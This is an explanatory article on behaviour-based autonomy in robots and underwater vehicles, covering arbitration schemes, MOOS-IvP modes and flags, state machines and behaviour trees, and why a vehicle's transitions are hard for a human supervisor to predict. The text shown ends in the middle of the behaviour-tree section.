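# Behaviour-based autonomy in robots and its transparency to human supervisors

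## Behaviours, supervisors and transparency

Behaviour-based autonomy is a way of controlling a robot with many small programs, called behaviours, instead of one large one. Each behaviour handles one aspect of the robot's task, such as following a route or avoiding obstacles. What the robot does at any moment depends on which behaviours are running and how the software resolves conflicting movement commands. Researchers have built indoor robots, land vehicles and marine craft this way since the mid-1980s. The supervisor usually watches the robot from a distance, without steering, and can see it change course without being able to tell why.

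An underwater vehicle surveying the seabed along a straight line might leave the line halfway and surface. Its supervisor, aboard a ship, would learn this from a position report and have to decide whether to act. The cause may be harmless. Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues (2010), in *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP*, describe a stock behaviour named PeriodicSurface, which has no effect for most of a mission but brings the vehicle up when its clock runs out, typically to take a satellite position fix. After the fix, the clock restarts and the survey can continue. But the vehicle could also have surfaced because of a command from another operator, a message from a neighbouring vehicle, or a fault. Each cause would require a different response, but the position report looks the same in every case.

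### From scripts to behaviours

Early underwater vehicles were usually easy for supervisors to follow. Acoustic links carry too little data for steering by remote control, so the first operators cautiously scripted each mission as a list of waypoints, positions to visit in order, with a depth and perhaps a speed for each. The sensors only recorded data for analysis after the crew had recovered the vehicle. With the list and a watch, a supervisor could work out roughly where the vehicle was and what it would do next.

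Better sensors, onboard computers and batteries made scripted missions seem wasteful. Benjamin and colleagues argue that a vehicle that can analyse a water sample on the spot may as well act on the result. Within about five years, the missions in their own laboratory changed from a fixed list of tasks to a set of modes, named phases that determine which behaviours may run. A vehicle can enter and leave a mode any number of times, depending on what it senses and what commands it receives, so nobody knows the order of modes at launch. One of several behaviours still follows the waypoint list, but another can divert the vehicle from it.

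Benjamin and colleagues describe behaviours as "self-contained mini-expert systems", modules that may keep a history of sensor readings or contain a planning algorithm. In *Hierarchical and State-based Architectures for Robot Behavior Planning and Control*, Allgeuer and Behnke (2018) instead use the word for an observable and coordinated pattern of activity. The difference matters to a supervisor because a pattern that looks like a single behaviour from outside may have no module of its own.

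### Arbitration

Two behaviours running at once can require different movements, such as continuing straight ahead to the next waypoint and turning away from a boat. Arbitration is the rule that determines what the robot does. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, identifies coordinating multiple behaviours as the key challenge for behaviour-based systems. A transition occurs when control passes from one behaviour or group of behaviours to another.

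The oldest rule is fixed priority. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that until the mid-1980s most researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution. Information passed through these parts in sequence, so the robot could not run until all of them were built. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) instead built complete controllers in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from touching anything, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant open space. A higher layer takes over by suppression, which replaces a message entering a lower module with one of its own for a set time, or by inhibition, which blocks a message leaving a module. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture. He wanted a robot that could pursue several goals, keep working when a sensor failed and gain new abilities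 without being rebuilt. He debugged the lowest layer, never altered it again, and relied on it to keep producing sensible movement whenever the layers above produced nothing in time. His robot ran for some hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although he noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

Under simple priority ordering, the highest-priority behaviour blocks the others, so the robot cannot partly satisfy two behaviours unless a designer writes the compromise by hand. Brooks wrote one such compromise, a module that adjusted the wandering robot's heading to steer it away from nearby obstacles. Allgeuer and Behnke report that adapting the architecture to more complex systems was difficult, but according to Yang, most implementations still use a fixed ordering because it is simple.

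Robots can combine behaviours by adding vectors, which makes compromise between them automatic. In *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, Arkin (1989) had each behaviour, which he called a motor schema, compute a velocity vector with a direction and a strength. The robot follows the sum. Goals pull the robot towards them, while obstacles push it away with a strength that grows linearly as it approaches. At distance *d* from the centre of an obstacle of radius *R*, the strength is *G*(*S* − *d*)/(*S* − *R*), where *S* is the distance at which the push begins and *G* is a gain set by the designer. Arkin's design has no layers. The robot creates a schema for each obstacle it detects and discards it once the obstacle is out of range, and doubtful evidence of an obstacle can produce a weaker push. He hoped that engineers could build, test and debug the schemas separately, and that computation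 would be quick because each schema needs only the vector at the robot's present position. However, vectors can cancel. If an obstacle completely blocks a pavement, the pull forward, the pressure to stay on the path and the push back add up to zero, and the robot stops. Arkin's remedies included a small random vector to dislodge the robot and a path-following schema that gives way until the robot has passed the obstacle. In a corridor, that schema must not give way, or the robot would drive into the wall. His own robot, HARV, faced a closed door at the end of a hall and rocked to and fro, which he compared to a fly at a window, until somebody opened the door.

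Under a third rule, each behaviour scores every action open to the robot, not just the one it rates highest. Behaviour *i* has a utility function *fᵢ*, which gives its scores, and a weight *wᵢ*. The robot takes the action *x* with the highest weighted total, Σ *wᵢfᵢ*(*x*). Suppose a survey line runs due east (heading 090), another boat lies ahead, and two behaviours of equal weight score four headings as follows (the numbers are invented).

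| Heading | Follow survey line | Avoid collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 030 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 045 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 060 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 090 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Scoring selects 045, which is neither behaviour's first choice but suits both fairly well. Fixed priority for collision avoidance would give 030. Adding two equal vectors along the first choices, 030 and 090, would give 060, the worst of the four, because a vector doesn't represent second-best options. Benjamin and colleagues chose scoring for the IvP Helm, the decision-making program in their open-source MOOS-IvP software, which typically repeats the calculation one to four times a second. They concede that scoring takes more computing than the alternatives, and they rely on earlier critics, including Pirjanian, Riekki and Rosenblatt, for the case against those alternatives.

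All three designs let engineers add behaviours one at a time, which is much of their appeal. Brooks added a new layer on top of working ones, and Arkin added another vector to the sum. In the IvP Helm, no behaviour's output depends on what the others produce in the same round of calculation, so changing one module does not require rewriting another. But behaviours that are independent in the code still interact in the robot's conduct. Arkin found that getting HARV through a doorway took some finesse in setting the gains and the angle of approach, even though each schema already worked on its own. Users of the IvP Helm often run simulations to confirm that their weights produce the mission they expect.

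Combining behaviours also produces behaviour that no one programmed. HARV travelled down the middle of corridors without any model of a corridor, because one schema drove it forward and another treated both walls as obstacles. An onlooker would naturally assume that it had a corridor-following program, and might then be surprised to see it go through an open door, which it could do if its forward direction pointed steeply enough into the wall.

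### Nested autonomy

Benjamin and colleagues use the term nested autonomy for an arrangement of many machines and people, intended for ocean observation. The observation covers more than 100 square kilometres and lasts days or weeks, which no single vehicle can manage. The innermost level is the individual vehicle, with its own sensors and behaviours. Vehicles form clusters and exchange messages within them, and field operators oversee the clusters. Communication is slower and carries less data at higher levels, so each level decides on its own timescale. A vehicle tracking a marine mammal by sound must do so without asking anyone, while an operator uses forecasts and shipping reports to decide where to deploy vehicles, or sends one ahead into the path of something moving through the area. Benjamin and colleagues consider central control infeasible under these conditions. They also doubt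 that leaving every decision to the vehicles would be best, since operators can contribute experience and intuition, but the mixture they propose is "heavily tilted toward autonomy".

The modes inside one vehicle can also be nested, but this differs from nested autonomy, which divides decisions among vehicles and people. A mode hierarchy organises the behaviours of a single robot, and one program on board evaluates it. For example, a mode named Active may contain a mode named Returning, and if a mission planner attaches collision avoidance to Active, it is also available in Returning. Nested modes and nested autonomy interact when an operator's command changes a vehicle's mode. If the vehicle that surfaced had switched modes, the cause might have been its own sensor readings or a command from a colleague at another console.

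### The supervisor and the definition of transparency

The operator in this scheme is a supervisor, who oversees one or more robots and can intervene but does not steer them continuously. A person driving a robot by remote control knows why it turned because they turned it, but a supervisor learns of the turn afterwards, sometimes long afterwards, and has to judge from little information whether to step in. Recalling a vehicle that surfaced only for a position fix wastes survey time, while ignoring one that surfaced because of a fault may mean losing it.

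The help supervisors need is usually called transparency, but the term has no single definition. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) uses the definition in IEEE P7001, the draft of the IEEE 7001 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from "an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder". The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction that are meaningful to the person who receives it.

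A depth reading from the surfacing vehicle is accurate and easy to read, but it does not meet these conditions because it does not explain the climb. A complete log of the vehicle's internal messages probably contains the cause, but few people could use it while watching several vehicles at once, so it does not qualify either. Since the definition also mentions designers, a chart of the mission's modes that the supervisor studies before launch can count as transparency, just as a live display can.

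### What, why and what next

A supervisor may want to know what the robot is doing, why it is doing it, or what it will do next, and answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

Archibald and colleagues concentrate on the first, which they call observability. In one of their examples, a person working alongside a survey drone needs to know whether it has finished an area before analysing the images. Their software agents follow explicit plans and are not behaviour-based, but the gap they found could occur in any design. In the programming language they started from, an agent drops a task whether it succeeds or fails, and nothing distinguishes the two cases. They added labels for pending, active, successful and failed tasks, and an estimate of progress, calculated by dividing the position of the current step by the length of the plan. An agent at the third of four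 steps shows 75 per cent. If that step fails and the agent starts on an alternative plan of five steps, the figure can drop to 40 per cent, and a supervisor would not be able to tell why. Archibald and colleagues checked their additions on a formal model with 44 states, which showed that the labels are accurate in that model but not whether people find them helpful.

An explanation gives the cause. For the vehicle at the surface, a display reading "PeriodicSurface active" would be an observation, and the explanation would be that the behaviour's clock had run out and a position fix was due. Explanations can be useful even when they come after the event. Archibald and colleagues mention a recorder by Bremner and others that logs a robot's beliefs and the plans it carried out so that investigators can reconstruct its decisions.

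People can sometimes predict what a robot will do without being able to explain it. Brooks reported that two people could herd his robot through doorways and between rows of disk drives. They needed to know only that it retreated from whatever approached, and nothing about modules or suppression. Such a rough idea of how a robot decides is called a mental model, and it is useful until the robot does something the model does not cover. Conversely, an engineer with a full log may be able to explain every transition in yesterday's mission but not predict the next one today, because it depends on sensor readings that the vehicle has not yet taken. The IEEE definition concerns causes and does not mention future behaviour. Yet the supervisor on the ship, deciding whether to send out a boat, may most need to know whether the vehicle is about to dive again.

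## Why the next transition is hard to predict

Whether a surfaced vehicle is about to dive again depends on a calculation that its software repeats several times a second. In the IvP Helm, the source code for this calculation is public and a manual explains each step, but the results can still surprise a supervisor. Following a single cycle makes the reasons clearer.

### One decision cycle

A MOOS-IvP vehicle runs many programs at once, such as one for navigation and another for the acoustic modem. The programs communicate through a shared database, never directly. Each program publishes named values to the database, such as 2.2 under the name NAV_SPEED, and receives updates for the names it has subscribed to. The helm is one of these programs, and Benjamin and colleagues divide its cycle into five steps.

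1. The helm reads new messages from the database and copies the values into a buffer. Every behaviour works from this buffer, so they all act on the same information.
2. It determines the mode by running logical tests on the buffer. It clears the previous mode first, so a mode lasts only as long as its tests succeed.
3. It queries each behaviour in turn. A behaviour can return a utility function, a list of values to publish, both, or neither. The order of the queries makes no difference.
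4. It multiplies each utility function by its weight, adds up the results and finds the action with the highest total.
5. It publishes this action as a desired heading, speed and (for an underwater vehicle) depth, along with any values from the behaviours.

The helm republishes its decision on every cycle, even if the desired depth has stayed the same for five minutes, because other programs might otherwise treat the value as stale and override the helm for safety. A second computer, running control software from the vehicle's manufacturer, then carries out the command. The helm has little information about how that computer does so, so even a supervisor who correctly predicted the command could not fully predict the vehicle's movement.

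Even a teaching example can have many possible actions. *Introduction to Helm Autonomy* (Benjamin, 2026) sets the Alpha mission as an exercise for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In this mission, the helm runs up to four cycles a second, and on each cycle it chooses among 14,760 combinations of 360 headings and 41 speeds.

### Run states and flags

A behaviour may take part in control only if it meets its run conditions. These are logical tests on the values in the buffer, and the mission planner writes them in a configuration file. On any cycle, a behaviour is in one of four run states:

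- Idle: at least one run condition fails.
- Running: all the run conditions hold.
- Active: the behaviour is running and has also produced a utility function.
- Complete: the behaviour has finished its task or reached its time limit.

By default, the helm deletes a behaviour for the rest of the mission once it completes. Planners can prevent this with the "perpetual" setting. Some behaviours, such as the one for loitering in an area, never complete unless the planner gives them a time limit.

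The difference between running and active behaviours matters most to a supervisor. *Intro to the IvP Helm and Behaviors* (Benjamin, 2026) explains that run conditions mostly reflect decisions made outside the behaviour, whereas a running behaviour becomes active through its own internal logic. A collision avoidance behaviour may run for an entire mission but produce no utility function while the other vessel is far away. A supervisor who knows the mission file and the current mode can work out that the behaviour is running, but not whether it is influencing the vehicle's course.

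Behaviours affect each other through flags. A flag is a named value that the helm publishes for a behaviour, depending on the behaviour's run state. The planner chooses the name and value in the configuration file, without changing the behaviour's code. An endflag marks completion, and other flags mark the idle, running, active and inactive conditions. In 2010 the helm posted all of these except the endflag on every cycle for as long as the state lasted. According to Benjamin's lecture, it now posts most of them only when the state changes, and planners who want a message on every cycle can use a separate runxflag.

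A run condition can test any published value, so one behaviour's flag can start or stop another. In the Alpha mission, for example, two behaviours run the same waypoint-following code with different settings. The survey behaviour requires DEPLOY to be true and RETURN to be false. When the vehicle has visited its last survey point, the helm posts the survey behaviour's endflag, which sets RETURN to true. This satisfies the return behaviour's run conditions, and the vehicle heads home.

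A flag can also suppress a behaviour temporarily. Suppose a planner wants to pause a sonar survey whenever the vehicle surfaces. The surfacing behaviour's activeflag could set SURFACING to true, and its inactiveflag could reset it to false. If the survey behaviour required SURFACING to be false, it would go idle shortly after the climb began and resume after the climb ended.

The helm publishes a flag in the last step of a cycle, so behaviours can respond to it only in the next one. This keeps them independent of one another within a cycle. At four cycles a second, the delay is a quarter of a second, so a chain of three flags takes less than a second. A supervisor who receives one position report a minute would see only the result of the whole chain.

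### How a small change in weight causes a large turn

The helm chooses the action *x* with the highest weighted total, Σ *wᵢfᵢ*(*x*), but the weights can change during a mission. Some behaviours calculate their own weights, and operators or other programs can change them by sending messages. The weight of the stock AvoidCollision behaviour depends on the distance to the other vessel. It is zero beyond an outer distance and reaches its maximum within an inner one.

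In this invented example, two behaviours, Transit and Avoid, score four headings. Transit has a weight of 1, and the last three columns give the weighted totals for three weights of Avoid.

| Heading | Transit | Avoid | Total (Avoid at 0.5) | Total (Avoid at 0.6) | Total (Avoid at 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30° | 80 | 30 | 95 | 98 | 110 |
| 60° | 50 | 90 | 95 | 104 | 140 |
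| 90° | 20 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 120 |

With Avoid's weight at 0.5, the helm chooses 0 degrees and ignores the obstacle, but at 0.6 it chooses 60 degrees. The choice jumps from one to the other when the weight passes 5/9 (about 0.56). The helm never chooses 30 degrees, because by the time 30 degrees scores more than 0 degrees, 60 degrees already scores more than both. It would choose 90 degrees only if Avoid's weight rose above 3.

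Suppose that Avoid's weight rises evenly from 0 when another boat is 150 metres away to 1 when it is 50 metres away, and that the scores stay the same. The weight would reach 5/9 at about 94 metres. The vehicle would hold its course with the boat at 95 metres, but begin a 60-degree turn with the boat at 94 metres. A supervisor watching the gap close steadily would see nothing to distinguish 94 metres from any other distance.

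The size of the jump depends on the shape of the utility functions. If Avoid gave the 30-degree heading 60 points instead of 30, the helm would choose 30 degrees for any weight between 1/3 and 1, and the vehicle would turn in smaller stages. The jump in the table occurs because Avoid gives few points to a slight turn and many to a larger one. Utility functions for real collision avoidance can have a similar shape. AvoidCollision predicts how close each manoeuvre would bring the two vessels and gives the minimum score to every manoeuvre that would pass within a set distance, including small turns that still pass too close.

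Adding more headings would not necessarily smooth out the jump either. Behaviours in the IvP Helm approximate their utility functions with linear pieces. If straight lines connected the utilities at the four headings in the table, the highest total would still fall at one of those headings, so the helm would still jump from 0 to 60 degrees.

With equal weights, the helm selects a heading of 60 degrees. Fixed priority for Avoid would give 90 degrees, and averaging the two best headings would give 45. A supervisor used to a fixed-priority robot would expect a sharper turn than the helm commands, even if both robots had the same behaviours and scores.

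### Survey, transit, surfacing and transit again

A chain of ordinary transitions can be just as hard to follow. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) describes an underwater vehicle that explores an area under a Survey behaviour. When it completes the survey, a Transit behaviour takes it towards the next waypoint. A GPS behaviour may interrupt the transit to bring the vehicle to the surface for a satellite position fix, after which the transit resumes.

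The three transitions have different kinds of causes. The first happens when an objective is completed, the second when a threshold is reached, and the third when an outside event occurs, the arrival of a satellite signal. A supervisor following the vehicle on a chart would see none of these causes. If the vehicle leaves the survey area, for example, it may have finished the survey, or a colleague may have cancelled the survey. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that an experienced operator could think of several reasons for each transition, while someone with little or no experience might not think of any.

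This example is an illustration, with no measurements of what operators actually guess, but it fits the helm's design. Experienced operators can list possible causes, but experience alone doesn't tell them which one is at work. More experience could make the list longer.

The settings of the IvP Helm's PeriodicSurface behaviour show what the supervisor would need to know. In teaching slides on writing behaviours, Benjamin (2024) gives an example with a period of 200 seconds and a limit of 600 seconds at the surface. The vehicle dives again when it receives a message named GPS_RECEIVED, or after 600 seconds if no message arrives, and then resets the clock for the next period. So a dive does not prove that the vehicle has obtained a fix. If it waited the full 600 seconds without a signal, it would continue its transit with an older and probably less accurate position estimate.

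Transit may not stop when the vehicle surfaces. PeriodicSurface scores only depth and speed, while a waypoint-following behaviour scores heading and speed. The helm can run both at once and combine their scores. Gavriilidis and colleagues call the surfacing a temporary interruption of the transit, which is how it appears from outside, but the helm's records could list the waypoint behaviour as active throughout.

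### Four causes of surprise

The simplest cause is that transitions can depend on thresholds the supervisor does not see. In the Alpha mission, the survey behaviour counts a waypoint as reached when the vehicle comes within 5 metres of it. It also accepts a near miss if the vehicle comes within 15 metres and then starts moving away. A vehicle that passes 14 metres from the point will carry on to the next one, but one that passes at 16 metres will probably loop back and try again, even though the two approaches look almost the same on a chart.

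Some thresholds can stop the vehicle. A stock behaviour named OpRegion monitors a boundary around the operating area, limits on depth and height above the seabed, and a maximum mission time. It produces no utility function, so it doesn't steer the vehicle away from these limits. If the vehicle crosses one, OpRegion can post an error that leads to an all-stop command. The vehicle may approach the boundary at full speed and then halt, with no change of course beforehand to warn the supervisor.

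Time limits are just as easy to miss. Any behaviour can have one, and its clock starts when the behaviour first meets its run conditions. By default, the clock keeps running if the behaviour later goes idle. Suppose a planner allows ten minutes for loitering, and the vehicle spends seven of them on another task. It will loiter for only three minutes in total, although a supervisor might reasonably expect the full ten.

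Chained flags make a transition hard to trace because its trigger may lie in another behaviour or another program. In the Alpha mission, the survey behaviour's endflag starts the journey home, but an operator's message setting RETURN to true would do the same. In a later lecture in the same MIT course, Benjamin (2026) describes another flag, which the helm can post each time the vehicle reaches a waypoint. Any waypoint can then start a new chain.

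To trace a chain, a supervisor has to know how the run conditions combine. *An Overview of MOOS-IvP and a Users Guide to the IvP Helm* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) works through the Alpha mission, where DEPLOY and RETURN can each be true or false. The four combinations produce three modes: surveying, returning and idle. To follow the mission, a supervisor would have to monitor both values and remember which mode each combination produces. Ten such variables would have 1,024 combinations.

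Small mistakes can also break a chain. The user guide notes that the database stores "true" and "false" as case-sensitive text. If a program sets RETURN to "False", the survey behaviour's test for "false" and the return behaviour's test for "true" both fail, so the vehicle does nothing even though it has been told to deploy. The guide recommends testing whether RETURN is anything other than "true", but according to Benjamin's lecture, such a test fails if no program has ever written a value to the variable. The Alpha mission avoids this by giving both variables a value at the start. The guide also recommends declaring the modes explicitly, so that nobody has to infer them from run conditions.

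Messages can change what a vehicle does without causing a transition. Planners can allow other programs to update a behaviour's settings during the mission. In Benjamin's lecture, one message lowers the survey speed from 2.5 to 0.5 metres per second and another restores it. The supervisor would see the vehicle slow to a fifth of its speed with the same behaviour active in the same mode. If an update contains an error, the helm ignores it and publishes a warning, so an operator who mistyped a command may see the vehicle continue as before.

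A third cause of surprise is a compromise that none of the behaviours would have chosen alone. In the heading example, Transit scores 0 degrees highest and Avoid scores 90 degrees highest, yet the helm chooses 60. The turn can't be predicted from the run states, because both behaviours are active just before and just after Avoid's weight passes 5/9. It can also happen without a flag being posted or a mode changing. Strictly, no transition has occurred, although anyone watching would think that a new behaviour had taken over.

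Benjamin and colleagues give a more realistic case from a simulation. Their MemoryTurnLimit behaviour protects towed equipment by discouraging turns that would take the vehicle back across its own path. It calculates the average heading over the last 20 seconds and heavily penalises any heading more than 45 degrees from that average. In the simulation, the vehicle reached a waypoint after a long leg at heading 180, and the next waypoint lay almost directly behind it. At first, the allowed headings were between 135 and 225. The average shifted as the vehicle turned, and after about 70 seconds the allowed range included the heading that the waypoint behaviour scored highest. Without MemoryTurnLimit, the vehicle made a very sharp turn at the same place. A supervisor who knew only the list of waypoints would have expected the sharp turn and might have mistaken the wide one for a steering problem.

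The fourth cause is that nobody knows at launch what sequence of modes the vehicle will follow. An exercise in Benjamin's lecture has four modes: loitering in region A, loitering in region B, returning and inactive. The vehicle normally alternates between the two regions until someone recalls it. But if messages can trigger any change of mode, each mode has three possible successors, and ten changes could produce 59,049 sequences. A planner could fit the four modes and their tests on one page, but could not usefully list every mission that might result.

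Even the set of behaviours can change during a mission. Planners can configure AvoidCollision as a template, so the helm creates a new copy for each vessel it has to avoid. Each copy completes once its vessel is far enough away. The mission file therefore does not show how many behaviours will be running an hour after launch, since that depends on the traffic.

### Is such a robot inherently unpredictable?

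The IvP Helm's decisions are largely predictable in principle. Anyone with the software could calculate the next command from the configuration file, the contents of the buffer and the internal state of each behaviour. The solver always finds the best total across all the available actions, without random search or rough estimates. Gavriilidis and colleagues also built their explanation system on the assumption that the vehicle's software is deterministic.

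The one exception Benjamin and colleagues mention is that the solver's choice is not deterministic when two actions tie for the highest total. The solver starts its search from the previous decision, so the helm will tend to keep its course. In the heading example, ties occur only when Avoid's weight is exactly 5/9 or 3, and a constantly changing weight would pass either value almost immediately.

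Timing adds a little more uncertainty. The configured number of cycles per second is a maximum, and a slow calculation can delay the next cycle. A message that arrives just too late for one cycle waits for the next. Two vehicles with the same configuration in nearly identical conditions could therefore turn a fraction of a second apart. This could matter in a close encounter, but it would hardly explain why a supervisor cannot tell whether a vehicle will surface in the next ten minutes.

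The supervisor's main difficulty is a lack of information, some of it about the past. To predict the wide turn in the simulation, a supervisor would need the vehicle's present heading and its headings over the previous 20 seconds. PeriodicSurface keeps a clock, and other behaviours can store histories. Two vehicles with the same position, heading and mode could therefore do different things next, and position reports, however accurate, would not reveal the difference between them.

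Even with complete information about the present, a supervisor could predict only the next command with certainty. Later commands depend on messages that have not arrived and vessels that have not come within range. Gavriilidis and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance everything that might happen during a mission. This limit applies to any robot that responds to its surroundings, however its designers organised the software, and a scripted vehicle avoids it only by ignoring most of what it senses.

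Engineers can use simulation to address part of the problem. In Benjamin's exercise, students run the Alpha mission at 20 times normal speed. The same method could show what a vehicle would do if another boat approached from the east or a satellite signal failed to arrive. It would not show which of these events will happen, and it would need to start from the vehicle's current internal state, which a supervisor on a ship may not have.

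How much a supervisor needs to know therefore depends on what triggers the transition. A surfacing triggered by a clock is easy to predict, because a supervisor who knows the 200-second setting and the time of the last dive can work out when the vehicle will next start to climb. The time of a turn to avoid another vessel is harder to predict, but knowing the rule can still help. In the invented example, a supervisor can correctly predict that the vehicle will turn if the boat comes within about 94 metres, even with no idea whether the boat will come that close. Transitions that depend on chained flags or stored histories require the most knowledge, because the supervisor has to know how several parts of the software interact.

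### The case for adaptive missions

The designers of the IvP Helm accept some loss of predictability because they consider scripted missions more wasteful. In their view, adaptation is a matter of degree. Even a vehicle that follows a fixed list of waypoints adjusts its heading in response to navigation readings. A vehicle with sensors that detect water quality, seabed type or other vessels can adapt much more, and can change the course of the whole mission. A planner who fixed the sequence of modes in advance would have to give up most of this adaptability.

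The vehicle also cannot wait for an operator to approve each transition. In the networks that Benjamin and colleagues describe, information takes 10 to 30 minutes to travel between the vehicles and their operators. By the time an operator had approved a turn to avoid another boat, that boat would have passed or hit the vehicle.

This is a strong argument for letting the vehicle decide, but the benefits depend on how supervisors respond. Gavriilidis and colleagues warn that when a vehicle doesn't do what its operators expect, they can lose trust in it and interrupt missions unnecessarily. An adaptive vehicle that its operators keep recalling might achieve less than a scripted one that they leave alone. Michael Benjamin, the first author of the 2010 case for adaptive missions, also co-wrote the 2022 paper that gives this warning.

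The argument for adaptive missions also justifies some causes of surprise better than others. A vehicle that responds to its surroundings cannot have a fixed sequence of modes, and one with several goals will sometimes compromise between them. But adaptation does not require a supervisor to be unaware of the 15-metre waypoint limit, or a mission to fail because of a capital letter. A planner could give the supervisor the settings of PeriodicSurface before launch, and the vehicle could still surface when its clock ran out.

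## Building legibility into the mission's structure

A mission file can contain everything needed to predict a transition and still be hard to read. In the Alpha mission, a supervisor who wants to know why the vehicle turned for home has to compare the run conditions of two behaviours and find the flags that change them. One remedy is to write the mission so that people can see where each transition occurs and what condition triggers it. Planners mostly use mode hierarchies, finite state machines or behaviour trees for this. All three take work before launch, but the vehicle needs no extra sensors.

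### Mode declarations in the Bravo mission

The IvP Helm has an optional feature called hierarchical mode declarations, which lets planners name the modes of a mission and state the tests that define them. Benjamin and colleagues demonstrate it with the Bravo mission, which has the same two tasks as Alpha. Two short blocks in the mission file define its modes:

- If DEPLOY is true, the mode is Active. Otherwise it is Inactive.
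- Within Active, if RETURN is anything other than true, the mode is Surveying. Otherwise it is Returning.

The helm stores the mode as text in a variable named MODE. At the start of every cycle, it empties MODE and works through the blocks in order. If DEPLOY and RETURN are both true, the first block sets MODE to "Active". The second block applies because MODE is now "Active", but its test on RETURN fails, so the helm adds the alternative name and MODE becomes "Active:Returning". A parent's block has to come before its children's, or the helm would test for a parent mode it had not yet set.

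This simplifies run conditions. The survey behaviour now tests only whether MODE matches Surveying, rather than testing DEPLOY and RETURN. A name matches if it is one of the colon-separated parts of MODE's value, so a behaviour attached to Active, such as collision avoidance, can also run in Returning. If the planner added a third mode under Active, collision avoidance could run there too without a change to its run condition.

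A supervisor could follow the whole Bravo mission by reading this one line of text. The vehicle starts in Inactive and changes to "Active:Surveying" when an operator sets DEPLOY to true. When the vehicle finishes the survey, an endflag sets RETURN to true, and the mode changes to "Active:Returning" on the next cycle. On arrival, two more endflags set both variables back to false, which makes the vehicle Inactive again. Both behaviours have the "perpetual" setting, so the operator can send the vehicle out again.

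Explicit modes also prevent some mistakes. In their user guide, Benjamin and colleagues warn that when modes are only implied by run conditions, a vehicle can end up in two modes at once or in none. Bravo's alternative names prevent this, because every combination of values leads to exactly one mode. Setting RETURN to "False" with a capital letter would leave the Alpha vehicle idle but does no harm in Bravo. If an operator typed "True", however, the Bravo vehicle would keep surveying instead of returning. The mode would remain "Active:Surveying", which might alert the operator that the command had failed.

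The helm ignores messages that set MODE directly, so operators can change the mode only by changing the values that the blocks test. This makes the mode a reliable summary of the latest tests. However, the blocks do not show what changed those values, so a supervisor who sees "Active:Returning" cannot tell whether the vehicle finished its survey or a colleague called it back.

Benjamin and colleagues claim that in more complex missions, declared modes save planning time, help planners find errors and make the helm's actions easier to understand during and after the mission. They support this with worked examples and do not report testing it on supervisors. Bravo is weak evidence, since it has only three modes and a four-row table can explain the same logic in Alpha. The user guide's larger, fictional hierarchy shows that such structures can also mislead. The vehicle can be in a parent mode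 without being in any of its children, because no alternative name covers the remaining cases, so a reader who assumed it was always at the bottom of the hierarchy would be wrong.

### Finite state machines

A finite state machine consists of states, each with a controller for one activity, and transitions between them, each triggered by an event. Engineers usually draw the states as boxes or ovals and the transitions as labelled arrows. Colledanchise and Ögren's textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) lists advantages of finite state machines, including that they are common throughout computer science and easy to understand.

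The underwater mission from the previous section, in which a vehicle surveys an area and then travels to a waypoint, would need four states:

- Survey leads to Transit when the survey is complete.
- Transit leads to Surface when a position fix is due, or to Finished when the vehicle reaches the waypoint.
- Surface leads back to Transit when the fix arrives or 600 seconds have passed.

A supervisor who knows the vehicle is in Transit can see that only two things can happen next. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the main benefit for an operator, because the arrows leaving a state determine every possible next action.

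Bravo's mode declarations don't specify transitions between modes. The helm calculates the mode from the current variable values, regardless of the previous mode, so the vehicle could go straight from Inactive to "Active:Returning" if someone set both variables to true. A reader can see what defines each mode but has to work out which modes can follow it.

Transitions between states become a burden when something can interrupt the robot at any time. If the vehicle must surface after a leak, the planner has to add a transition to the emergency state from every other state. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, point out that *N* states have *N*² possible transitions, and that each transition makes one state depend on another. Ten states could have 100 transitions, counting those from a state back to itself.

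Iovino and colleagues measured this drawback on a robot that drives to a cube, picks it up, drives to a delivery point and puts it down. A plain sequence of these actions needed 5 nodes and 4 arrows. To let the robot recover from failures at any point, they added a selector, a state that checks the situation and chooses where to resume. The new machine had 6 nodes and 18 arrows. It is more robust but helps a supervisor less, because the selector has an arrow to every action and the drawing alone does not show which one the robot will follow from there.

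Planners can group states into a hierarchy so that the chart shows fewer arrows, but some state machines have no chart. In the software that Allgeuer and Behnke built for a humanoid soccer robot, the code inside each state triggers the transitions, and no table lists them. They consider this an advantage because it allows more flexible transitions. Their goalkeeper keeps a queue of future states, such as waiting for a button press, walking to the goal and then monitoring the ball. The queue would give an observer a good idea of what comes next, but the robot can clear and refill it whenever the situation changes.

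### Behaviour trees

*On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees* (2022) compares a state machine's transitions to the GoTo statement of early programming languages, which makes a program jump to another line and continue from there. It compares a behaviour tree to a function call, after which the program returns to where the call was made. Computer game programmers developed behaviour trees because large state machines had become hard to maintain, and roboticists later adopted behaviour trees too.

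A behaviour tree runs in response to a regular signal called a tick. The software sends each tick to the root, the node at the top, at a frequency that the designer chooses. The tick travels down through the branches, and every node it reaches returns one of three results: success, failure or running. Most trees use four kinds of node:

- A condition checks a fact and immediately returns success or failure.
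- An action carries out a command. It returns running until the command has succeeded or failed.
- A sequence ticks its children from left to right. It stops at the first child that returns failure or running, and returns the same result. It returns success only if all its children succeed.
- A fallback also ticks its children from left to right, but stops at the first one that returns success or running. It returns failure only if all its children fail.

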